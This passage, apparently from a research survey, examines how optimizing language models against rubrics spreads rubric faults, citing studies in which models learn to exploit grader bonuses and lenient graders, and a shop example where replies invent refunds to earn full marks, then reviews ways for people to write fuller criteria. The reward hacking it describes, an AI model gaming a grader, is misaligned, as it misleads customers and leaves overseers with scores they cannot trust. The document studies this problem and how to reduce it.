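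The undergraduates in the Korean study are the closest to non-experts among these authors, although they knew the language well. They started from an official framework that gives expression 10 of 45 points (22%), and their rubric gave it 50 of 100. Of those 50 points, 10 were for creative wording, but another 20 were for spelling and sentence construction. This fits the idea that less experienced authors favor what is easy to count, but it is one rubric by one small group, and the students may have cared more about language.

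A deployer who writes criteria for their own business knows the refund terms, the usual complaints and what calms an angry customer better than any outside expert. But the physicians wrote criteria for one conversation at a time, so they could ask for a particular drug by name. The deployer's list covers many conversations, so it has to ask for "an appropriate solution" and then explain what makes a solution appropriate for a broken kettle, a late delivery and a missing receipt.

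## What optimization does to faulty criteria

A reply that invents a refund gets full marks under the shop owner's three criteria. This does little harm while the model rarely invents one, but optimizing for the criteria can make such replies common.

### Choosing the best-scoring reply

Suppose the shop owes a customer nothing, and 5% of the replies the model might write invent a refund. Only these score 8/8. The shop generates *n* replies independently and sends the one with the highest score. The customer then gets a false promise whenever at least one of the *n* replies contains one, which has probability

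1 − 0.95ⁿ

The first column of results below uses this formula. The second shows what happens if only one reply in a thousand contains an invented refund. In the third, the rate is 5% again, but half of the honest replies are also assumed to score 8/8, because the grader accepts a plain statement that there is no refund as telling the customer what refund they will get. The shop then picks at random among the top scorers.

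| Replies generated | 5% invent a refund | 0.1% invent a refund | 5% invent a refund, half of honest replies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 16 | 56% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 64 | 96% | 6.2% | 10% |

The model is the same in every row. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies turns an occasional mistake into the normal result because the mistake scores higher than any other reply. If honest replies can score just as high, the damage stays small.

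A fault that the score neither rewards nor penalizes does not spread this way. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives full marks to both this answer and a fully correct one, so selection alone would not make the error more common. An omission is most worrying when breaking the unwritten rule helps an answer meet a written one.

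Selection also makes the fault easier for the owner to find. Suppose, as before, that one complaint in ten comes from a customer who is owed nothing and that the owner notices half of the invented refunds. By the formula in *What Prompts Don't Say*, the owner would need to read 1,197 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of noticing the problem, but only 61 replies that had each been picked over 63 others. Testing a rubric on ordinary outputs can therefore miss a fault that is much easier to find in optimized ones.

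Programmers run into the same problem when they let a model try again until its code passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a limited set of tests and checked them against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second, and extra attempts could not remove these false passes. When the researchers penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

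More attempts do not always make false passes more common. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that measured accuracy was higher with automatic checks than with manual ones, and that this gap persisted however many attempts were made. How much more common a fault becomes depends on how strongly the score favors it over good work.

### From choosing replies to training on them

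Reinforcement learning also compares several replies to the same request, but it then changes the model, so the next batch starts from a different mix. Most of the studies discussed here use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies, often 16, and the grader scores them. Training makes a reply more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The standard version measures the distance in standard deviations:

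advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of 16 replies invents a refund and scores 8/8, while the other 15 score 5/8. The false reply has an advantage of about +3.9, and each honest one has about −0.26. These advantages would be the same if the false reply led by only one point in a hundred, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when a group contains only two different scores. In practice, replies also differ on other criteria, which can obscure a small lead, but giving a faulty criterion a small weight is not reliable protection.

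Training can only reinforce what the model does. If 5% of replies invent a refund, 44% of 16-reply groups contain no invented refunds, and a group whose replies all score the same provides no training signal. When a group does contain an invented refund, the update makes invented refunds slightly more common, so later groups contain more of them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a known fault to the score. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical conversations and general instructions. An ordinary grader scored each answer, and a second grader added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They recorded the bonus separately so they could see when the model began to exploit it.

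In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478 of training, and tended to begin earlier when the feature already appeared more often in successful answers. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

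In the other two combinations, the model never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that the rewarded features (blessing phrases in one case, a particular format in the other) were too rare in those tasks for the model to find them in time. A faulty criterion that does no damage in one training run may therefore do a lot in a longer one.

### Why things the criteria omit get worse

A model that invents a refund earns points directly for doing so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a more general argument, which covers qualities that no criterion mentions and that the model earns nothing for violating. The paper considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an optimizer whose target includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resource.

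If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can raise the score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resource on an attribute in the target. The score is therefore at its maximum only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof does not assume that the score penalizes the omitted attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but only the first two are in the target. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' attention and the space on the screen. Suppose that no value can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

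| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target (first two) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout, while the true value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. Someone who checked halfway through would correctly report that optimization had helped.

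The full theorem is that optimizing any incomplete target eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level, if certain conditions hold. More of each attribute must always increase the true value, and the target must keep rising with each attribute it includes. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to allow the loss. The optimizer must also run to completion.

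A rubric for complaint replies meets these conditions only partly. A reply has limited length and the customer has limited patience, so an extra paragraph of apology competes with clarity. But a second apology doesn't raise the score on a yes-or-no criterion. Some omitted qualities also improve along with the listed ones, since a model that learns to offer a sensible next step may understand complaints better in general. And training usually stops long before it reaches a limit. The theorem explains why an omission can become harmful, but it doesn't predict when or by how much.

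Human employees also work under incomplete targets. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares faulty rewards with employment and business contracts, which never cover every case. It points out that people also take into account what their community considers wrong. A shop assistant with a bonus for telling customers about refunds would usually know not to invent refunds. A language model has similar defaults, but optimization can gradually remove them.

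Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the target during optimization. Each stage can bring an improvement if the person always targets the attributes that currently matter most and updates them before the world has changed much. This assumes that the person knows which attributes those are and that the optimizer does not waste resources. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, comparing pairs of responses during training and adding criteria based on the differences found. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

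### A cheap grader's mistakes become a habit

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what happens when a model trains on rubric scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric, written by a language model. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else the same.

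A panel of three leading models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. If the training grader's scores rise and the panel's do not, the rubrics cannot explain the difference, because both graders used the same ones.

To follow this over time, the researchers compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria for which the training grader had just begun to give credit:

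exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject the same four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count, which keeps the estimate low.

| Training grader | Medical prompts | Scientific prompts |
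|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the cheap grader, about two-thirds of the apparent progress was credit that the whole panel rejected. This share, the exploitation rate, may have risen partly because real improvements became scarcer. The panel's scores are consistent with this, since they rose from 25% to about 38% by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the training grader's score kept climbing. The exploitation rate rose similarly in models two and four times as large, so using a more capable model did not solve the problem.

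Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. With the cheap grader, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Later training with the cheap grader therefore undid some of the early gains, though the model still ended above its starting point.

The researchers then used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited verdicts by what had gone wrong. The graders made three kinds of mistake, here with examples from the shop:

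| What the grader did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires an apology and an explanation, and the reply only apologizes. |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a refund amount, and the reply says that "we'll make this right". |
| Matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact requirement | 29.4% | The criterion requires the repair terms, and the reply mentions that repairs exist. |

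GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements. Splitting compound criteria would prevent many such cases. Under the instructions given to all the graders, an answer needed only one of the examples that a criterion introduced with "such as" or "including". An owner who writes "explains the customer's options, including repair and replacement" and wants both should therefore state that both are required.

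A second study found the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant difference in strictness between the two graders could not make their scores move in opposite directions. The two studies are not fully independent, because both come mainly from Scale AI and use the same cheap grader.

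*Rubric Dropout* also tried randomly dropping 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. With this change, the 8B model ended near 53% on scientific questions instead of 46%. Dropping criteria reduces the effect of one that is easy to exploit, but it cannot add one that the rubric's author never wrote.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried putting the rubric into the untrained model's instructions. The panel gave its medical answers 75%, about twice the best score from training with the cheap grader when the model could not see the rubric. Those rubrics listed the facts that each answer should contain, so the comparison favors the instructions. Still, a shop owner whose criteria are the same for every complaint could put them in the model's instructions before paying for training. The model would follow a bad criterion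 there too, but without training's repeated search for whatever scores highest.

### A good grader and an incomplete rubric

Replacing the cheap grader with a strong one fixed most of the misreadings. To see whether training with the strong grader also improved the answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained medical model to the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

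The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The first column below shows how the ratings changed with training on these prompts, and the second shows the same comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
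| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in almost every other way. Their average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Using the strong grader reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the cheap grader and by 0.95 in the matching comparison with the strong one. The science run with the strong grader came closest to avoiding the loss, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

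The researchers suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which give credit when an output contains something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which they defined as checking that the output is free of errors or avoids something unwanted, carried 8.6%, and the rest were unclassified.

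| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains particular facts or topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. It is easy to write a rubric that rewards content more than it penalizes faults, because an author can list the facts a good answer contains but can hardly list every way an answer might be misleading, rambling or subtly false. The shop owner's rubric is even more one-sided, because all three of its criteria, worth eight points in total, reward a reply for containing something.

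Physicians who write criteria by hand show a similar tendency. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight was presence-based and 22.5% absence-based. The two kinds of judging also conflicted less there. Excluding ties, the trained model won under the rubric but lost to the original when judges had no rubric on 33.0% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70.4% of the other prompts. This fits the explanation, but the models did not train on HealthBench's criteria, so the comparison does not show what training on a physician's rubric would do.

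### How firm the explanation is

The evidence for the presence-based explanation is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no relation to length. The share of an answer's claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting presence-based criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, each about as likely to be false as before. Establishing the cause would require training models on versions of the same rubrics that give more weight to avoiding faults, which they leave to future work.

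The judgment that the trained answers were worse also comes from language models. The panel of models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that test covered single criteria, not overall quality. The instructions for judging without a rubric were also not neutral, because they named conciseness as one of the five qualities and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. Patients or doctors, who were not asked, might have minded the length less, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

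The main model had only one training run for each combination of field and grader, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The model was small and old by 2026. The rubrics were machine-generated and specific to each prompt, unlike a deployer's general list, which gives a model fewer facts to pile up but also has fewer criteria that could catch a mistake.

### Training on rubrics often helps

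Developers still optimize models against rubrics, which suggests that doing so doesn't ruin everything a rubric leaves out. Chen and colleagues cite research in which checklists of separate criteria consistently did better than models trained to give a single overall score. The fairest test is whether models improve by measures other than the rubric and grader used to train them.

Some of the early evidence falls short of that standard. Gunjal and colleagues reported that training with rubrics produced HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on an overall mark without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and this test, so its tendency to give undeserved credit may have inflated the gain. They also found improvements of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where a lenient grader makes much less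 difference.

They also compared criteria from different sources. A model scored 34.8% on HealthBench after training on physicians' criteria, 35.9% after training on machine-generated criteria based on reference answers, and 32.0% after training on machine-generated criteria written without reference answers. Training on an overall mark gave 23.9%. In this setting, having criteria for each question affected the score more than who wrote them.

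Human judges provide better evidence. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write research plans using criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. For each of 100 research goals, three machine learning experts compared the trained model's plan with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

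The experts' detailed answers show a drawback like the one in the medical study. They usually preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the requirements (77.1%) and for soundness (72.5%), but preferred them less than half the time for clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). The plans had become more complicated. The grader's instructions during training included checking that plans used money and effort efficiently, but the grader, a copy of the original model, judged this poorly.

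Goel and colleagues had also taken precautions. Plans kept getting longer in early experiments, so they penalized any plan over 750 words. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness and overlooked flaws. They also tracked scores from a stronger grader that was not used in training. These scores began to diverge from the training scores after about step 120, and the experts judged the version of the model from step 100.

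*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model for creative writing on a fixed rubric with training it on one that grows. Training on the fixed rubric stopped improving the model within a few hundred steps, although the training score kept rising almost to its maximum. The growing rubric starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and the newest criterion gets half of the total weight. In this method, a copy of the original model compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the model trained on the fixed rubric beat the original 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the new method. People preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

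These successes are compatible with the failures. In most of the runs with a weak or fixed target, quality rose with the score at first, as in the content-recommendation example, but the two later diverged. A model can still learn a great deal about the qualities a rubric includes, even if the rubric omits others. The harm from an omission depends on how strongly the omitted quality conflicts with the score and on when training stops.

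None of these studies trained a model on criteria written by a non-expert deployer. The shop owner's rubric contains a more direct conflict than most of the criteria they used, so replies to customers who are owed nothing may not improve even early in training.

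## Prompts and training that help authors write down more

The shop owner can add a rule against invented refunds before optimization starts only if they think of it. In a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, business students failed to write down about half of the objectives they later ticked on a list. A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), investigated why and tested several simple ways to help people write down more.

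### Thinking too narrowly or too shallowly

The researchers first had 94 students imagine buying a poster for their room, write down what mattered to them, and then tick everything that applied on a list of 36 objectives. They then asked the students why they had not written down some of the objectives they ticked. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, as in "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described thinking too shallowly, for example by not giving the question enough thought. Only 6% of the students said they could not put their objectives into words.

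If these explanations are right, someone who thinks only about tone needs a reminder of other topics, while someone who stopped after two minutes needs a reason to continue.

Bond and colleagues also reanalyzed their data from 2008. They sorted the objectives on each master list into four categories, such as the tangible and the psychological benefits of an internship. For each student, they ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had written down without help. In the first study, the fullest category held an average of 2.60 such objectives, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories played no role in memory. The emptiest held 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. They concluded that students had concentrated on some categories and neglected others.

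This comparison is much weaker evidence than it seems, because ranking categories by how many written objectives they hold will usually show a gap between the fullest and the emptiest, even by chance. Suppose a student ticks 14 objectives, four in each of two categories and three in each of the others, and had earlier written down six of them at random. The fullest category would then hold 2.48 written objectives on average, and the emptiest 0.57. The real students ticked 13.6 objectives on average and had written down 6.0, so chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern.

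Students missed objectives even in their fullest category, but the data do not show that shallow thinking was the reason. The evidence for the two causes is therefore mainly what students said about themselves. The later experiments are more useful because they show what helped, whatever the cause.

### What made people add objectives

Category headings may help people list more of their objectives. In one study, twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. Given a second page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more. But the study had no comparison group, so the increase may have come more from having a second attempt than from the headings.

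In the next experiment, 158 business students had only one attempt at listing what mattered in choosing an MBA program. Some started with a blank page, some with five headings, and some with four sample objectives.

| Help given | Objectives written | Relevant objectives still missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four sample objectives | 10.5, after an adjustment for the samples | 10.8 |

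The headings made the lists longer but no more complete. The samples did not make the lists significantly longer, and students who saw the samples missed more. Similarly, in memory experiments, seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so they may have focused students on that one topic. A more varied set might do less harm, but none was tested.

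The largest experiment tested prompts for people who think they have finished listing their objectives. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship, the researchers randomly gave each student one of six instructions. Five began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more without too much extra effort.

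| Instruction | Students who added anything | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 20.0% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any others | 87.7% | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 86.5% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94.0% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 86.7% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any others under four headings | 81.4% | 3.56 |

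A plain request to review the list had almost no effect, which matters for anyone designing a form that ends with "Anything else?" The warning had a large effect, but the experiment cannot show which part of it worked. A higher target led people to add more, even though most fell short of it. Adding headings to the warning had no statistically reliable further benefit.

Experience with the decision did not help either. About half of the students had already chosen their internship, and their first lists were as short as those of students still choosing. A shop owner who has answered complaints for years may likewise leave criteria out of a first list.

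Appan and Browne (2010) tested the effect of repeated requests for software requirements in *Investigating Retrieval-Induced Forgetting During Information Requirements Determination*. People asked to recall information several times tended to repeat what they had recalled first and leave out other relevant facts. A second attempt therefore needs something new, such as a warning, a target or a different question.

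### Questions from an interviewer

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments that compared ways of finding out what customers want from software. Interviews, preferably structured ones in which the analyst prepares the questions, were among the most effective. Sorting cards, ranking items and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not appear to matter. An employee with a good set of questions might therefore be able to interview the shop owner, though none of these experiments concerned rubrics.

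*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, added 13 experiments to an earlier review and again favored interviews. Laddering, in which the interviewer arranges a person's answers in a hierarchy, did almost as well but was harder to apply. The interviewer often asks why something matters to find a more general goal, and how to achieve it to find a more specific one.

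These rankings are rough because the experiments differed too much, and reported too few statistics, for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Instead, they mostly counted which experiments had results in the same direction. Only three of the nine papers they added contributed to the findings that changed. One experiment whose participants had little experience with the subject tended to find no difference between techniques. A deployer usually knows the business well but may know little about how a model's replies go wrong, so either the rankings or this lack of difference could apply.

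The interviewer's choice of questions makes a large difference. In *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, Rogich and Browne (1998) asked 45 adults what an online grocery shop should do, when such shops were rare. One group answered bare questions beginning with "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why". A second answered questions based on a theory of how people organize knowledge. The third answered questions the researchers had designed for the task, some about goals, processes and data, and others meant to counter habits such as overconfidence. All three groups got about the same number of questions.

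| | Bare question words | Knowledge theory | Designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requirements | 30.8 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| General topics | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed topics | 3.1 | 6.2 | 19.3 |

The designed questions produced more than twice as many requirements as the bare ones. The gain was mostly in detail, since the difference in general topics was not statistically significant. The researchers were testing their own technique, but neither the interviewer nor the person who coded the answers knew the hypotheses. *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001) also reports that the designed questions drew out the most requirements.

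None of the questions mentioned groceries, so an interviewer can reuse them for other projects. The result also suggests that "why?" on its own is a weak prompt. Bond and colleagues recommend a more specific version, in which an analyst asks why each objective on a person's list is important. They say this often uncovers more basic objectives, but they did not test it.

Written prompts can help without an interviewer. In *Generating User Stories in Groups with Prompts* (Read, Callens and colleagues, 2011), 71 students described features for a website where students could trade textbooks. Some groups worked without interruption, and others heard a new prompt every few minutes. The prompts asked, for example, what a user would do before and after using a feature, what goal it served, and what else it needed to work. Prompted groups wrote 122.1 descriptions on average, compared with 47.5 for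 the others.

The researchers had prepared 101 categories of features. They report that prompted groups covered an average of 50.9 and unprompted groups 31.6. The 50.9 figure is probably too high, because the paper also gives averages of 42 and 49 for the two kinds of prompted group, and the overall average must lie between them. Prompting still helped, but even prompted groups missed about half the categories. Letting students see one another's ideas made no detectable difference.

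### Training people to state requirements

Unlike prompts, which help people with the list they are writing, training aims to make them better at writing later lists. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training does this with 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. Participants saw examples of an application at work, such as a travel chatbot or a customized game of tic-tac-toe, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Using a complete list of each application's requirements, the researchers counted how many the prompt stated correctly. They also counted how many of the intended features appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

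Half of the participants practiced with a tutor chatbot for 40 minutes between two tests. The tutor compared what they wrote with the full list of requirements and hinted at the most serious fault. If someone forgot the title above a Tetris board, the tutor might ask what belonged there. If someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces, it might show them a game in which pieces could move upward. The other participants watched a 20-minute tutorial on prompting and then practiced with ChatGPT.

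| | Requirement training | Standard tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall score, out of 100 | 19.1 | 0.7 |
| Gain when o3-mini, a later model, followed the prompts | 23 | 2 |
| Revised a requirement after seeing the output | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The requirement training reduced omissions from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. People improved more at including requirements than at stating them precisely. After training, they still scored only 40.9 on average, and nobody scored above 63.

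An automatic prompt rewriter could not replace the training. Running it on the second group's prompts raised that group's gain to only 7.3 points. It could add a common requirement, such as a message for a tied game, but in 51 attempts it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. Even a newer model has little basis for guessing a requirement specific to one game or shop.

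Ma and colleagues think the trained group improved because it received consistent feedback on requirements. The tutor could give that feedback only because it had the full list of requirements, and nobody has such a list of what the shop owner wants. The participants also had the application in front of them and learned to notice and describe its features, which is different from remembering what they themselves want. The trained group also spent longer on the second test, 19 minutes compared with 14, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort. The study did not check whether the skill lasted beyond the session.

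### What the extra lines contain

A person who has to add nine items may pad the list, and several of these studies show signs of repetition. The doctoral students added 4.5 lines on average, but these covered only 2.9 master-list objectives that their first attempt had missed. The internship experiment counted added lines but did not report how many covered new objectives. If the proportion was the same, the 4.87 lines added under the highest target would have covered about three new objectives.

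In the textbook study, prompted groups wrote 2.6 times as many descriptions as unprompted groups but covered only about 1.5 times as many categories. Some of the extra descriptions may add useful detail, since two descriptions in the same category can contain different requirements.

It is harder to tell whether the added objectives were trivial. On average, students rated the internship objectives they added on the second attempt 7.23 out of 9 for importance, and their first ones 7.28. The doctoral students' ratings were also similar, at 7.3 and 7.7. These averages show that the second attempt uncovered important objectives, but they leave out any trivial ones that matched nothing on the master list, because students rated only the objectives they had ticked there.

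Duplicates and minor criteria distort the weights in a rubric, though they do little harm in a list of wants. Bond and colleagues describe a decision with 30 objectives, of which perhaps five would enter a formal comparison of the options. They advise using only fundamental objectives in the comparison, meaning ones that matter for their own sake, because including an objective that is only a means to another would count the same benefit twice.

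In the shop example, the criteria "explains how to send the kettle back" and "explains the repair process" may both be there because the owner wants customers to know what to do next. The owner could combine them, or keep both if a reply that gives only one of these explanations is noticeably worse. Asking why each criterion matters can uncover something the owner wants but hasn't written down, and can also show that two criteria share a purpose.

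### A procedure for deployers

The steps below combine these findings. None of the experiments involved people writing criteria for an AI grader, so "tested" here means tested on personal decisions or software requirements.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down everything a good output should do or avoid, without looking at examples. | Partly tested. Sample objectives did not help, but the researchers tried only one set. |
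| 2. Assume that half is missing and try to double the list. | The warning and targets of three, six and nine are tested. Doubling is the researchers' recommendation. |
| 3. Go through headings, such as kinds of customer, facts, tone, and things a reply must never do. | Headings lengthened lists but added no reliable benefit to the warning. These particular headings are inferred. |
| 4. For each item, ask what happens before and after it and what else it depends on. | Tested as part of a set of prompts, not separately. |
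| 5. Ask why each item matters. | Recommended but not tested on its own. Laddering, which often uses this question, did well in comparisons. |
| 6. Only then read an existing list and add whatever applies. | Tested. People recognized many more objectives even after the most successful prompts. Leaving the list until last is a recommendation. |
| 7. Merge items with the same purpose and drop those that would not change which output is better. | Inferred from how duplicates and minor criteria affect scores. |

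The existing list in step 6 could come from a trade association, a colleague or a language model, although a model's suggestions also need checking. If several people are responsible for the replies, Bond and colleagues advise each person to complete a list alone before the group talks, because discussion can draw everyone toward the first ideas they hear.

The shop owner would have several chances to find the missing rule. Under the heading for things a reply must never do, the owner would list prohibitions, which the original three criteria lacked. At step 4, the owner might remember that someone has to check the purchase date before promising a refund. At step 5, the owner might explain that customers should hear what refund they will get so that they know what to expect. Promising money that will never arrive would defeat that purpose, so the owner should add a criterion that replies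 promise only what the shop's terms allow.

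## Criteria drafted by domain experts, lay users and language models

An employee who answers complaints, a few customers, or a language model could write the first draft of the rubric instead of the shop owner. The model could produce a page of criteria in seconds.

### What dietitians, clients and models write

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had domain experts, lay users and language models write criteria for the same tasks. The experts were five dietitians and five math teachers. The lay users were five people who had received professional nutrition advice and five who had worked with a tutor or teaching assistant. Only one of these 20 people, a lay user, had written criteria for a model's outputs before. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote criteria from brief instructions.

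Each field had three tasks, such as advising someone about a breakfast cereal or giving a hint to a student stuck on an algebra problem. Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then changed or added criteria after reading three AI answers.

Dietitians based their criteria on their training. One wanted the answer to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fiber. Lay users asked for plain language, a clear layout and food they could afford. Language models mostly restated the prompt. For example, one model wrote that the answer should give clear, practical dietary advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, which gives a grader little information beyond the prompt.

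The table shows how many criteria the average author wrote on some of the nutrition topics, before and after reading the answers.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | none |
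| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Only the dietitians anticipated that a good adviser might need to ask questions. None of the lay users wrote a criterion about diet safety, and the dietitians mentioned clarity only after seeing unclear answers. Each group had five authors, so one unusual person can shift an average considerably.

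After reading the answers, people often added criteria about what was missing or wrong, while the models wrote criteria describing what the answers already contained. When an answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude them, but the models did not. All three groups also wrote criteria for features the answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists.

Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but a model wrote a criterion that called for a breakdown of the next steps. A deployer who combined the two lists without reading them closely would have a rubric that no hint could satisfy.

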